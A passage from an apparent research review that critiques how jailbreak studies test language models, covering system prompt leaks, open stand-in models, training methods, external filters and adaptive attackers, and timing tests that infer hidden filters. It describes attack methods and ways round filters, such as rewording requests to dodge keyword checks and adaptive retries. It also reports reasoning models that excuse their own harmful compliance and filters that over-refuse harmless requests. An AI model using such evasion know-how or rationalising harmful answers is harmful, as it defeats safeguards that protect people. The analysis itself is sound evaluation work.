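Other security material is less careful. F5's *Module 7*, a training course from a network security company, compares a leaked prompt to leaked source code. The comparison is reasonable, but it suggests that a leak is less alarming than the course implies, since much secure software has public source code. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, gives a leak a severity of 6.5 out of 10 and cites OWASP. Ordinary users of Open WebUI, a program for chatting with models, could read prompts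 that only administrators were supposed to see. This is a breach of confidentiality and may deserve its score, but it involves no jailbreak, because the program revealed the text without anyone asking the model for it.

### What researchers can claim

A researcher who has extracted a system prompt first has to show that it is genuine, because models can invent plausible instructions or repeat real ones from another source. When a user appeared to have obtained the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, Willison noted that the model might have searched the web and found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. Comparing the text with a published version helps, as does getting the same text repeatedly in new conversations with web search turned off.

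If the extracted text proves to be the real system prompt, researchers can report that the product disclosed its instructions, and can describe any passwords or private data in them. They can't yet claim to have bypassed the chatbot's safety measures, because they would first have to send harmful requests and show that some succeed. To show that the leak helped, they could give the prompt to one group of attackers, withhold it from another, and compare the groups' success rates.

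Leaving out the system prompt makes sense in a paper about training, especially if the researcher runs an open model without filters. The result then shows how the model behaves without a developer's instructions. Tests through a company's API support only a weaker claim, because the company may add its own prompt, as xAI did with Grok 4 Fast. Many papers don't report whether they used an API or ran the model themselves.

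The result is weak evidence about the finished product, and no standard correction can make up for the difference. Removing the prompt made Grok 4 far easier to attack in SplxAI's test but made Llama 3.1 8B harder to attack in the experiment by Beyer and colleagues. To test conditions closer to those in Claude's app, a researcher can add Anthropic's published prompt to an API test, but should describe the result as an approximation because the app uses that version in only some chats.

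## Tests on models trained in different ways

Outside researchers can change a system prompt in seconds, but they can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude. To learn how training affects an attack, they have to compare models that other people trained or train small ones themselves. Many attack papers skip this comparison. They call any chatbot that refuses harmful requests "aligned", break one, and report a flaw in alignment or RLHF. That conclusion is justified only if "aligned" refers to a single property that all such models share, and researchers who have compared models have mostly found that it does not.

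### Vicuna as a stand-in for ChatGPT

Researchers began using open models in place of commercial ones partly because some attacks need a model's weights. GCG, an influential attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses a model's internal calculations to search for a string of apparent nonsense that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to it. Nobody outside OpenAI could run that search on ChatGPT, so Zou and colleagues ran it on open models and tried the resulting strings on commercial ones.

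Open models also stay the same. *JailbreakBench*, a public set of 100 harmful requests with standard code for testing attacks, gives "evolving proprietary APIs" as one reason nobody could reproduce many earlier results. It suggests that researchers submit results for Vicuna and Llama 2 so readers can compare attacks directly.

Vicuna was an odd stand-in for a chatbot with safety training, because it had no preference training of its own. The Vicuna Team (2023) took Meta's LLaMA, which only continued text, and fine-tuned it on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the same basic method but with 125,000 conversations. Vicuna presumably learned to refuse by imitating the conversations in which ChatGPT had refused.

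The Vicuna Team wrote that the model "has not been sufficiently optimized to guarantee safety", and put OpenAI's moderation filter in front of its online demo. Researchers who downloaded Vicuna got the model without the filter. Any who broke it showed that imitating a safety-trained chatbot is a weak safeguard, but they did not show that RLHF can be defeated, because Vicuna was trained without RLHF.

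The success rates in *JailbreakBench* depend heavily on which model stands in for the target when the attack is developed. For GCG, *JailbreakBench* tested the two GPT models with strings found on Vicuna.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (another model rewords the request) | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| A popular hand-written prompt | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
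| A hand-made template plus random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

Vicuna's results are close to GPT-3.5's for two of these attacks but differ by 90 points for the hand-written prompt, which OpenAI had probably patched. Llama 2 looks almost immune in every row but the last. Some of its resistance may come from a general tendency to refuse, since it refused more than 60% of harmless requests on the same topics, compared with 9% for Vicuna.

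### Thirteen models and one kind of attack

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) is the most thorough test of whether GCG strings carry over between models. It covers 13 open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Six of them, two versions each of Llama 2, Google's Gemma and Starling, were safety-trained with RLHF or direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the reward model. The other seven, including Vicuna, Koala and Guanaco, were not. The paper contrasts models "aligned by preference optimization" with models "aligned by fine-tuning", which learned to refuse only by copying examples.

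The researchers used 25 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful instructions, choosing them from a subset that other researchers had selected for variety. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the answers. Because some models comply with harmful requests even without an attack, the paper reports the change that a string causes:

ΔASR = max(0, success rate with the string − success rate without it)

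A model that answers 30% of plain requests and 50% with the string added would score 20 points.

Meade and colleagues first searched for strings on the models that Zou and colleagues had used, either Vicuna alone or Vicuna with Guanaco. They found three strings for each setup and tried them on all 13 models. Some transferred to Koala, Guanaco and MPT. On the six preference-trained models, the average gain was close to zero. Two other automated attacks also transferred poorly to those six.

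Searching on the preference-trained models themselves didn't help much. Even with up to 24 hours of searching per string, the strings found on the larger Llama 2 added only 4 points on average against that same model. Strings found on one size of Llama 2 did not work reliably on the other. The researchers could still reproduce the 2023 results on the models that Zou and colleagues had tested, so the earlier experiment was sound, but its choice of models was too narrow to support its conclusion about aligned models in general.

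They then looked more closely at fine-tuned models, some of which they trained themselves. One was the Llama 2 base model fine-tuned on answers from Llama 2's chat version. On ordinary tests with harmful requests, it was about as safe as the preference-trained models, and safer on average than one version of Starling. Yet after 100 steps of the search, the strings had raised the success rate by at least 40 points on this model and other fine-tuned ones, but had not raised it on Starling or on Llama 2's chat version, whose answers this model had learned from.

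This is good evidence that models which refuse the same plain requests can differ greatly under attack. The evidence that preference training causes the difference is weaker, because several of the preference-trained models had also undergone extensive testing by human attackers, and the 13 models differed in base model and data.

The models also differed in their system prompts. Llama 2 and Starling had Llama 2's default safety prompt, while Vicuna and Guanaco had a bland description of a helpful assistant. OpenChat, which had no preference training but still resisted the transferred strings, had the safety prompt too. The prompt can't fully explain the resistance, because Gemma resisted without a system prompt. The fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 was still easy to break, even though its training included the safety prompt.

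Only one pair of models in the study differs solely in training method. Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, once by fine-tuning and once by DPO, and the DPO version broke just as quickly. They suggest that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work properly. That is plausible, but the study still has no controlled test that supports its main comparison.

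GPT-3.5 is another awkward case because it had preference training, yet Zou and colleagues had found that strings from open models worked on it. Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, which might have given the two models similar weaknesses. Meade and colleagues report results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but draw few conclusions from them, because OpenAI may have patched the attack and they did not know which filters or system prompts were in use.

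A model that resists transferred strings can also still be very vulnerable to other attacks. In the table above, GCG succeeds on 3% of requests to Llama 2, while a more carefully designed attack succeeds on 90%. A researcher might conclude that preference training solves the problem after reading only the study of transfer, or that it achieves nothing after reading only the last row.

### Keeping the base model the same

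A cleaner test is to train copies of one base model in different ways. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) did this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* with Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on example answers, one on examples that also reasoned about why a request was safe or harmful, and one on pairs of better and worse answers, using a preference method called ORPO. The table gives the success rate of 2,000 jailbreak prompts.

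| Training | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 47.8% | 44.2% | 35.3% |
| Examples with reasoning | 45.3% | 38.6% | 36.6% |
| Preference pairs | 21.8% | 3.4% | 18.8% |

Preference training gave the best robustness on all three models, which supports the explanation that Meade and colleagues could not establish. But the same method left Gemma more than five times as robust as Qwen3, so even the exact name of the method is weak evidence of how hard a model is to break. The preference-trained Gemma also refused 31.6% of a set of harmless questions, compared with 0.8% for the copy trained on reasoning.

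The comparison is not quite as clean as the paper claims. Preference training needs a worse answer to pair with each good one, so the copies trained this way learned from a different set of prompts. ORPO also uses a fixed set of pairs, whereas in RLHF the model keeps writing new answers. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating alignment as something a model either has or lacks, and their results support that well.

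Robustness can also fade with further training, even on harmless data. In *When Do Model Internals Help* (2026), a DPO-trained model resisted two jailbreaks better than models protected in other ways, both before and after such training. However, its robustness also fell the most, with attack success rising by an average of 27 percentage points.

The training a model receives before safety training also affects its safeguards. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared copies of a model that had received either ordinary web pages or safety material at the end of their first round of training. The same preference training (DPO) then weakened refusals, probably because its data rewarded something else, but it weakened them less in the copy that had received safety material. Two papers that report attacks on "a DPO-trained model" could therefore be describing models with very different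 safeguards.

### Refusals lost without an attack

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that a model can lose most of its refusals when nobody is trying to remove them. They tested nine open models that reason before they answer. Developers had made these by further training existing models on subjects such as mathematics and programming. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 plainly harmful requests, while the reasoning versions did so for between 60% and 95%.

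The requests contained no disguise or trick, but in some cases the model's own reasoning supplied an excuse for answering. Asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, for example, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, then helped. Such reasoning appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so it explains only some of them. The models could still recognise harmful requests, since those tested on this labelled the same requests as unsafe at least 95% of the time.

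Training on as few as 1,000 examples of science problems and puzzles was enough to cause the change. Yong and Bach then retrained one 7-billion-parameter model with just 50 safety examples added to the training data, after which it refused more than 95% of the harmful requests and was no worse at mathematics. They set a low threshold for counting an answer as harmful, 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but that can't explain a rise in harmful answers from under 5% to 60% or more, since both figures were measured on the same scale.

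As with Dolly in the test by Shen and colleagues, plain requests already succeed so often on these models that an attack can add little. Unlike Dolly, these models were developed from models with working refusals, but people trying to improve their mathematics removed most of that safeguard before any attack began. Running the plain requests first takes almost no effort and would reveal the problem.

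### Stock wording and intent

A low score on plain requests doesn't prove that a safeguard is strong either, because the score depends on which requests the researchers use. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used set, rely heavily on openly criminal phrases such as "without getting caught", which a real wrongdoer would have little reason to type. More than 45% of the requests in AdvBench are also near-copies of another, so a test on 50 of them may cover far fewer than 50 different harms.

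Golchin and Wetter then had a language model remove the incriminating language from the requests while keeping their harmful aim. Across ten models from several companies, the average attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. They conclude that models refuse mostly in response to stock wording and much less in response to intent.

The rewriting changed the wording of the requests but also moved many of them out of the real world and into a setting such as a game, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of wording. People have long used fiction to get chatbots to comply, and it could account for much of the rise. Separating the two effects would require one version that changes only the wording and another that changes only the setting. The same model, GPT-5.1, rewrote the requests and judged the answers, though its safety verdicts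 matched the majority of three human experts in 90 of 100 cases.

The commercial models in the study may have hidden filters, and a filter that reacts to crude phrases would produce the same pattern as a model that does. Filters are unlikely to be the main cause, because Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model that people often run without one, went from 4% to 92% on AdvBench.

If the conclusion is right, "defeating safety training" could mean either overpowering a refusal that the model would normally apply to that kind of request or finding a request that the refusal never covered. Both count equally toward the success rate, but the remedy for the second is more varied training examples, and it is weak evidence about whether preference training can work. The conclusion would also limit what Meade and colleagues showed, because their nonsense strings left the AdvBench wording in place, so the preference-trained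 models could still react to the stock phrases. In the rewriting test, all ten models, whatever their training, gave harmful answers to more than 70% of the reworded requests.

### What stand-ins are good for

The argument for testing open models is still strong. A researcher who downloads a model knows that no company has put a filter in front of it, and can keep the exact copy for others to test, which matters because even two compressed copies of one model can give very different results. The researcher can also retrain the model and attack it again, which is how Nguyen and colleagues, and Yong and Bach, measured the effect of a particular kind of training. An outsider can't do any of this with ChatGPT.

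These advantages help researchers explain how the stand-in fails, but they don't make it resemble the product. Nearly half of the papers that Evertz and colleagues reviewed drew conclusions about untested models. A stand-in can also mislead if researchers developed the attack on it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry test of many models, has a rule against scoring any model used to create or tune its attacks, because those attacks would work unusually well on that model. It acknowledges that one small Qwen model may look weaker than it is because it was used to choose the attack settings. The benchmark also notes that the models in the original attack papers may have been easier to break than newer ones. Both concerns apply to Vicuna, an early model on which researchers developed attacks for years.

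An attack that succeeds on Vicuna is evidence about Vicuna, and perhaps about other models that learned to refuse by imitation. To support a claim about preference training, researchers need to try several unrelated attacks on matched versions of one model, with and without that training.

Developers can train such versions of their own models. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI compared two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training, one taught to refuse and the other to give safe completions. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 and found broadly similar patterns, though those two models also differed in design, data and ability. The research APIs that Schwinn and colleagues want from companies would be far more useful for studying safety training if they included matched pairs like the first.

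## Tests that add filters around the model

An attack that works on a downloaded model might fail on a commercial chatbot with filters, or work only on the requests that the filters miss. Researchers can test this by putting filters around the model and running the attack again. Most jailbreak papers skip this step, although filters can change the results a lot.

### Ten attacks and six filters

In December 2025 Xin and colleagues published the broadest of these tests. They merged five collections of harmful requests, removed requests that overlapped in meaning, and kept 417 in ten categories. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, the counterpart to a request for a bomb-making tutorial is a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved.

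The researchers tried ten published attacks on seven models, though not every attack on every model. Five of the models were small open ones, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-4 judged the answers. The researchers then ran six filters over the results. OpenAI's moderation tool, Llama Guard, PromptGuard and InjecGuard are classifiers trained for filtering. GradSafe examines how a prompt affects a model's internal calculations, so it can check only inputs. For the sixth filter, the researchers asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, whether a text described harmful behaviour.

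They write the whole system as

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

The expression is evaluated from the inside out. The inner filter checks the prompt P and either blocks it or passes it on. The model (LLM) answers any prompt that passes, and the outer filter checks the answer. For each combination of attack, model and filter, Xin and colleagues report the share of prompts and the share of answers that the filter flagged. They also report the pass rate, which is the share of attempts flagged at neither stage, and the usual attack success rate with no filter added.

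Without filters, one attack that combines a template with a random search got Mistral-7B to give harmful answers to 99% of the requests. Averaged over the six filters, 4% of the attack's attempts went undetected. Five of the filters caught every attempt, so the average reflects only GradSafe, which missed 22%.

Filters also change which attack looks most dangerous. CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a coding task, got harmful answers from Mistral-7B only 42% of the time. But OpenAI's filter flagged 3% of its prompts and missed 64% of its attempts altogether. The same filter caught every attempt by the attack with the 99% success rate. Testing the model alone would therefore rank the wrong attack as more dangerous for a system that uses OpenAI's filter.

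### Why a pass rate is not a success rate

The Mistral figures roughly match a fall in attack success from 99% to 4%, but only because nearly every answer was harmful. The pass rate counts every attempt that escapes detection, including those that the model refused. It therefore leaves out the middle of the three shares that multiply to give a system's success rate, the share of prompts that the model answers harmfully.

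DeepInception, an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction, produced no harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B, but its average pass rate on that model was 24%. Anyone who mistook the pass rate for a success rate would conclude that adding filters had made the system more dangerous.

A true success rate for the system would count only attempts that produced harmful answers and went undetected. If a is the share of attempts with harmful answers and p is the pass rate, the share that meets both conditions is between a + p − 100% and the smaller of a and p. The table applies these limits to results with OpenAI's moderation tool. The last column is calculated from the other two and does not appear in the paper.

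| Attack and model | Harmful answers, no added filter | Attempts undetected | Possible success rate with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template and random search, Mistral-7B | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN, Mistral-7B | 98% | 37% | 35–37% |
| AutoDAN, Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 45% | 0–6% |
| CodeChameleon, GPT-4o | 71% | 41% | 12–41% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 27% | 0% |

In the two AutoDAN rows, Llama 3.1 has the higher pass rate, but the filtered Mistral system gives at least five times as many harmful answers. Refusals contain nothing harmful for an output filter to flag, so a model that refuses more can easily have a worse (higher) pass rate.

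Xin and colleagues seem to make this mistake once themselves. They notice that the two Llama models are hard to break but have higher pass rates, and infer that the attacks that succeed on them are stealthier. They may be right, but many unflagged refusals would produce the same pattern.

Some entries in the study's tables also can't be correct. PromptGuard flagged 99% of the prompts that an attack called PAIR produced for GPT-4o, so at most 1% could have gone undetected, but the listed pass rate is 29%. This error raises the average over the six filters from about 33% to 38%. Errors of this size are too small to explain the large differences in the study, but they could explain a gap of a few points between two attacks.

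### False alarms

A filter's detection rate means little without a test on harmless requests, because a filter could stop every attack by blocking every message. The 417 counterparts provide that test. The first two columns below cover plain requests with no jailbreak, and the last covers PAIR's attempts on Mistral-7B.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | PAIR attempts undetected |
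|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation tool | 77% | 5% | 18% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 9% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 53% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 8% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 0% |

PromptGuard flagged every request, harmful or not, so its perfect score against PAIR doesn't show that it can tell attacks from ordinary requests. Meta built it partly to find instructions hidden in third-party documents, and Xin and colleagues counted its "injection" label as a detection. A user's ordinary request is also an instruction, which may be why the filter flagged them all. PromptGuard's result also weakens one of the paper's main findings, that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, because a filter that flags everything will always meet that standard. The finding doesn't depend on PromptGuard alone, since o3 did almost as well with far fewer false alarms.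 But o3 took about seven seconds and cost about a cent for each exchange it checked, which is a lot to add to every message in a popular chatbot.

Even a 6% false alarm rate would be a serious problem in ordinary traffic. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful (an invented figure) and that a company runs Llama Guard on 100,000 requests. It would catch 96 of the 100 harmful ones and block about 6,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks would be correct. The false alarm rate in real use should be lower, because the harmless requests in this test are meant to resemble harmful ones, while most real requests are about ordinary things like recipes or spreadsheets. Still, a company worried about annoying its customers has a strong reason to choose a more lenient setting than a researcher would, and that setting will miss more attacks.

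### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filter

Xin and colleagues chose the filters themselves, and it may be that no company uses those filters with those models. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran a more realistic test on its own models, with and without the filter from its official service. One of them, R1, is a reasoning model that anyone can download. *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (Security Boulevard, 2025) reported that DeepSeek found R1 "relatively unsafe" with the external safeguards switched off.

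The filter first compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and the answer to another DeepSeek model, V3, along with written safety standards, and V3's verdict determines whether the exchange is retracted.

DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions on 28 kinds of harm, half in Chinese and half in English, and combined them at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o sorted the responses into safe answers, unsafe answers and rejections, which include blocks by the filter.

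| System | Plain questions: unsafe | Plain questions: rejected | Jailbreaks: unsafe | Jailbreaks: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

A jailbreak paper that tested R1 alone would report a success rate of about 86%, twenty times the 4.3% for the filtered system. The 86% applies to someone who runs a copy of R1 without adding a filter, while the 4.3% is the better guide to DeepSeek's own service, at least for attackers who use ready-made templates.

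With the filter on, both models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain questions. The templates that worked well on R1 apparently also made the attempts easy for the filter to spot. V3's instructions as a reviewer begin with a warning about jailbreaks and role-play, which must have helped. V3 also reviewed its own answers and could recognise harm in them. Yong and Bach saw something similar when reasoning models answered requests they had themselves labelled unsafe.

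DeepSeek does not report how often the filter wrongly flags harmless questions, which matters because the filter raised rejections sharply. The word "retracted" also suggests that a user might see an answer before it disappears. DeepSeek would count that as a rejection even if an attacker had already copied the text.

In DeepSeek's comparison with its competitors, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 30.4% of the jailbreaks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 26.2% and OpenAI's o1 to 12.1%. DeepSeek treats those figures as results for whole systems, including any filters the companies had in place. If that is right, they should be compared with R1's 4.3% with filters, which makes R1 look the safest of the four. R1 would rank last by a wide margin if its 85.9% without filters were used instead.

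o1 rejected 79.8% of the jailbreaks, and DeepSeek also concludes that o1 relies heavily on an external filter. This is a guess, since DeepSeek had no way to observe such a filter, and guesses like this lead to misattribution. OpenAI had trained its o-series models to reason about the company's safety rules and refuse, so the model itself may have written most of those rejections.

### An industry benchmark and its missing filters

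In October 2026 MLCommons, an industry group that develops tests for AI systems, published its first complete jailbreak benchmark. Across eight systems, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain harmful requests to 18.65% under attack. The systems were almost certainly tested without added filters, so a company choosing a chatbot could be misled if it took these figures as a measure of how products behave.

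The eight systems are open models that MLCommons accessed through Together AI, a company that hosts models for other businesses. They include DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* doesn't describe a filter around any of them, but it doesn't rule one out at Together AI. The method is meant to work on any system, whatever is behind its interface, and MLCommons expects systems with "guardrails" to resist jailbreaks better than bare models. MLCommons did not test that prediction in this release because it left out closed commercial systems.

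The benchmark used 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and reported results for 11 attacks. MLCommons chose requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely but most had answered safely, so that attacks would have some refusals to overcome. The 11.08% therefore doesn't estimate how often these models fail on harmful requests in general.

The averages also combine very different results. Unsafe responses rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models but fell for three of the five large ones. MLCommons suggests that those three may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or given disguised answers that the automated judge misread. DeepSeek's filtered systems had also given fewer unsafe responses under attack, but these three models apparently had no filter, so a fall alone does not show that a system has one.

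Unsafe responses about weapons of mass harm rose from 3.65% to 17.85%, one of the largest increases for any subject. This increase is also the least likely to carry over to a commercial product, because developers concentrate their filters on such subjects, as Anthropic does with Fable 5's biology classifiers. The increase for violent crime, from 1.56% to 16.67%, may carry over better if a product has no special filter for it.

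MLCommons deserves credit for publishing its judge's error rates, but they are hard to apply to the benchmark's results. On answers that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses, however few were unsafe. It flagged only 18.65% of responses under attack. The labelled answers must therefore have been much harder to judge than the average benchmark response, perhaps because they included fewer plain refusals. Correcting the benchmark's figures would require the judge's error rates on the benchmark's own responses.

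### Attackers who try again

The main objection to these tests of filters is that the attacks weren't designed to beat the filters. Xin and colleagues call one of their attacks "Adaptive", but it adapts only to the model. Its search rewards prompts that make the model more likely to comply, with no penalty for bizarre text that a classifier could detect. DeepSeek's 2,232 templates were fixed before the test began, whereas a real attacker who is blocked can try something else.

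The same attack can adapt to filters in one study and not in another. *SoK* (2025), a review of guardrails against jailbreaks, separates attacks that send every guardrail the same prompts from those that change their prompts based on the responses they get. It puts TAP, in which one model keeps revising prompts for another, in the adaptive group. Xin and colleagues also used TAP, but they reported a single success rate for it on each unfiltered model and then ran every filter over the results, so TAP apparently never had to revise its prompts to get past a filter.

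Defences do much worse when attackers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, including filters, with success rates above 90% for most. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power who could see a filter's confidence scores, which a chatbot does not show its users. They also tested the filters against prompt injection, not requests for harmful information. The results are still good evidence that a filter's score on old attacks can be almost useless for predicting how well it will stop new ones. However, the 90% figure does not predict how often jailbreaks would succeed against a commercial chatbot.

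Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) ran a smaller experiment with a much weaker attacker, reported in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. They tested two open models on 300 harmful requests. Their strongest defence adds safety instructions around the user's message, then has the same model check its own answer in a fresh context. This check acts as a filter, though not a separately trained one. They first sent each request once, then gave a small attacking model up to ten attempts at each. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were as follows.

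| Defence | One fixed prompt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Safety instructions and answer check | 9.7% | 45.0% |

Repeated attempts contributed more to the attacker's success than clever prompts did. Its first attempts did about as well as the fixed prompts, and most of the increase in success came from later attempts. On a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that never saw the model's replies still got past the defence on 41. However, if every attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 64% of the time, so some requests must have been much harder than others.

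Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that fixed tests show "roughly three times more protection" than such defences provide, but their figures support a milder claim. The defence stopped 71% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the fixed test, and 39% when the attacker had ten attempts. In percentage points, it prevented slightly more in the second case, 29 against 24. The defence was still worth having, but its failure rate was 45% with ten attempts, far above the 10% in the fixed test. It also increased needless refusals of harmless questions, from 9.6% to 19.6% on this model and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama 3.1 8B.

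An earlier version of their defence shows a risk of two-step filters like DeepSeek's. To spare harmless requests, they used a classifier to decide which messages needed protection. It cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those accounted for 73% of all the successful attacks. DeepSeek's keyword list has the same role, because V3 reviews an exchange only if the question contains a listed word. The jailbreak templates in DeepSeek's test left the original question and its keywords in place. An attacker who reworded the question to avoid those keywords might skip the review, and the 4.3% doesn't measure how often that would work.

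Even without any adaptation, results depend on the choice of test prompts, as they did for the filters that Shen and colleagues tested. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of plain harmful prompts, compared with the 96% that Xin and colleagues found on a different set. Against three kinds of jailbreak, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%. An attacker can exploit such differences by trying several known methods and keeping the one that works.

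None of these experiments includes account monitoring, which could help the defender. A company that sees ten failed attempts to get weapon instructions might ban the user before the eleventh, though a ban would not stop someone with many accounts.

A test on a bare model can therefore greatly overstate the risk from a commercial product, and a filter tested on fixed attacks can look far more protective than it is. For DeepSeek's service, 85.9% is much too high and 4.3% is probably too low against a determined attacker, but we can't tell from these results where the true figure lies between them. To measure it, researchers would have to keep the filter on while the attacker searches, count only the harmful answers that reach the user, and put harmless requests through the same system. Bayoumi and colleagues did all of this with one consumer graphics card and a laptop, so cost is not a good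 reason to skip the experiment.

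## Inferring hidden safeguards from outside

People who test a commercial chatbot usually have to guess whether a filter has been added to the model from what any user can observe: how long a reply takes, what error comes back, whether text appears and then vanishes, and whether the website behaves differently from the API or a downloaded copy. *MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the NDSS security conference, was an early attempt to identify hidden defences by measuring them instead of assuming them.

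### Timing Bard and Bing Chat

Deng and colleagues first ran 85 known jailbreak prompts on four chatbots. The prompts succeeded 21% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 7% on GPT-4, but less than 1% of the time on Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The GPT models also named the policy that a request had broken, while Bard and Bing gave only a general refusal. The researchers suspected that Bard and Bing had undisclosed filters.

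To find out, they borrowed a technique from attacks on databases. If a website gives no useful error messages, an attacker can tell its database to pause for five seconds when a guess is true, then time the reply. Chatbots write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the length of a reply affects how long it takes. Tests with harmless requests confirmed this, though only weakly for Bing, where the correlation between length and time was 0.47, so length explained about a fifth of the variation.

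Each test message combined a harmless request, such as one for a poem of a set length, with a forbidden one. A service that checks requests should reject the message at once, whichever request comes first. One that checks only finished answers should take about as long as it does for a harmless message. One that checks text as the model writes it should block the answer almost immediately if the forbidden request comes first, but only after the poem if it comes second.

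| | Harmless question first | Forbidden question first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if the service checks the request | Fast | Fast |
| Expected if it checks the finished answer | Slow | Slow |
| Expected if it checks text during writing | Slow | Fast |
| Bard (harmless messages took 3.4–10.5 s) | 3.7–10.1 s | 1.1–1.4 s |
| Bing Chat (harmless messages took 10.1–20.2 s) | 13.2–21.6 s | 4.4–4.9 s |

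Both services were much slower in one order than in the other. Deng and colleagues concluded that Bard and Bing probably checked their replies while writing them and did not check requests. To test further for an input filter, they asked a yes-or-no question that mentioned pornography, and both services answered it. This rules out a filter that blocks every mention of pornography, but a filter that judges whether a request is harmful could easily have let such a mild question through.

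In their last test, they checked for keyword matching. They asked for text with a plainly forbidden word at a chosen position, reasoning that a keyword filter would stop the reply as soon as the word appeared, while a filter that analyses meaning might take longer. The table compares these replies with harmless answers that ended at the same position.

| Position of the word | Bard, harmless | Bard, with word | Bing, harmless | Bing, with word |
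|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 3.4 s | 3.7 s | 10.1 s | 12.6 s |
| 100 tokens | 5.7 s | 4.5 s | 13.4 s | 15.2 s |
| 150 tokens | 7.8 s | 8.2 s | 17.0 s | 18.5 s |
| 200 tokens | 10.5 s | 11.9 s | 20.2 s | 22.1 s |

The later the word was supposed to appear in the reply, the longer the reply took. This is the paper's best evidence for a filter on the output, since a model that simply refused would have taken about the same time regardless of the word's position.

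The statistics support keyword matching less well than the paper suggests. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work. Deng and colleagues averaged the p-values of the eight comparisons, got 0.07, and concluded that the differences were not significant. But p-values can't validly be combined by averaging, and seven of the eight comparisons were significant at the usual 5% level. The eighth had a p-value of 0.56, which accounts for nearly all of the average. Bing's replies also came 1.5 to 2.5 seconds later than the harmless ones, and by the paper's own reasoning, extra time is a sign of a filter that analyses meaning. The delay may also be noise, because Bing was about three seconds slow in one of the earlier tests, which had no planted word.

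### Other causes of delay

Deng and colleagues modelled each chatbot as a text generator plus a content moderator, which leaves out refusals learned in training. A model without any filter might write the poem and then decline the forbidden question, which would be slow. If the forbidden question came first, it might quickly decline the whole message in one sentence. The tests that changed the order of the questions therefore can't distinguish a filter from a well-trained model.

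Bard's refusal times fit a trained refusal rather well. Its harmless answers took about one second plus a twentieth of a second per token, so refusals that took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds had time for roughly two to eight tokens, about the length of "I can't help with that." The same calculation for Bing gives a fixed delay of more than six seconds, but its refusals took less than five. Either the refusals skipped a step that ordinary answers went through, perhaps a web search, or the linear estimate fails for very short replies.

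A simple and useful control would have been to send the same paired questions to an open model running without a filter. If that model had also responded more slowly in one order than in the other, the pattern could not count as evidence of a filter.

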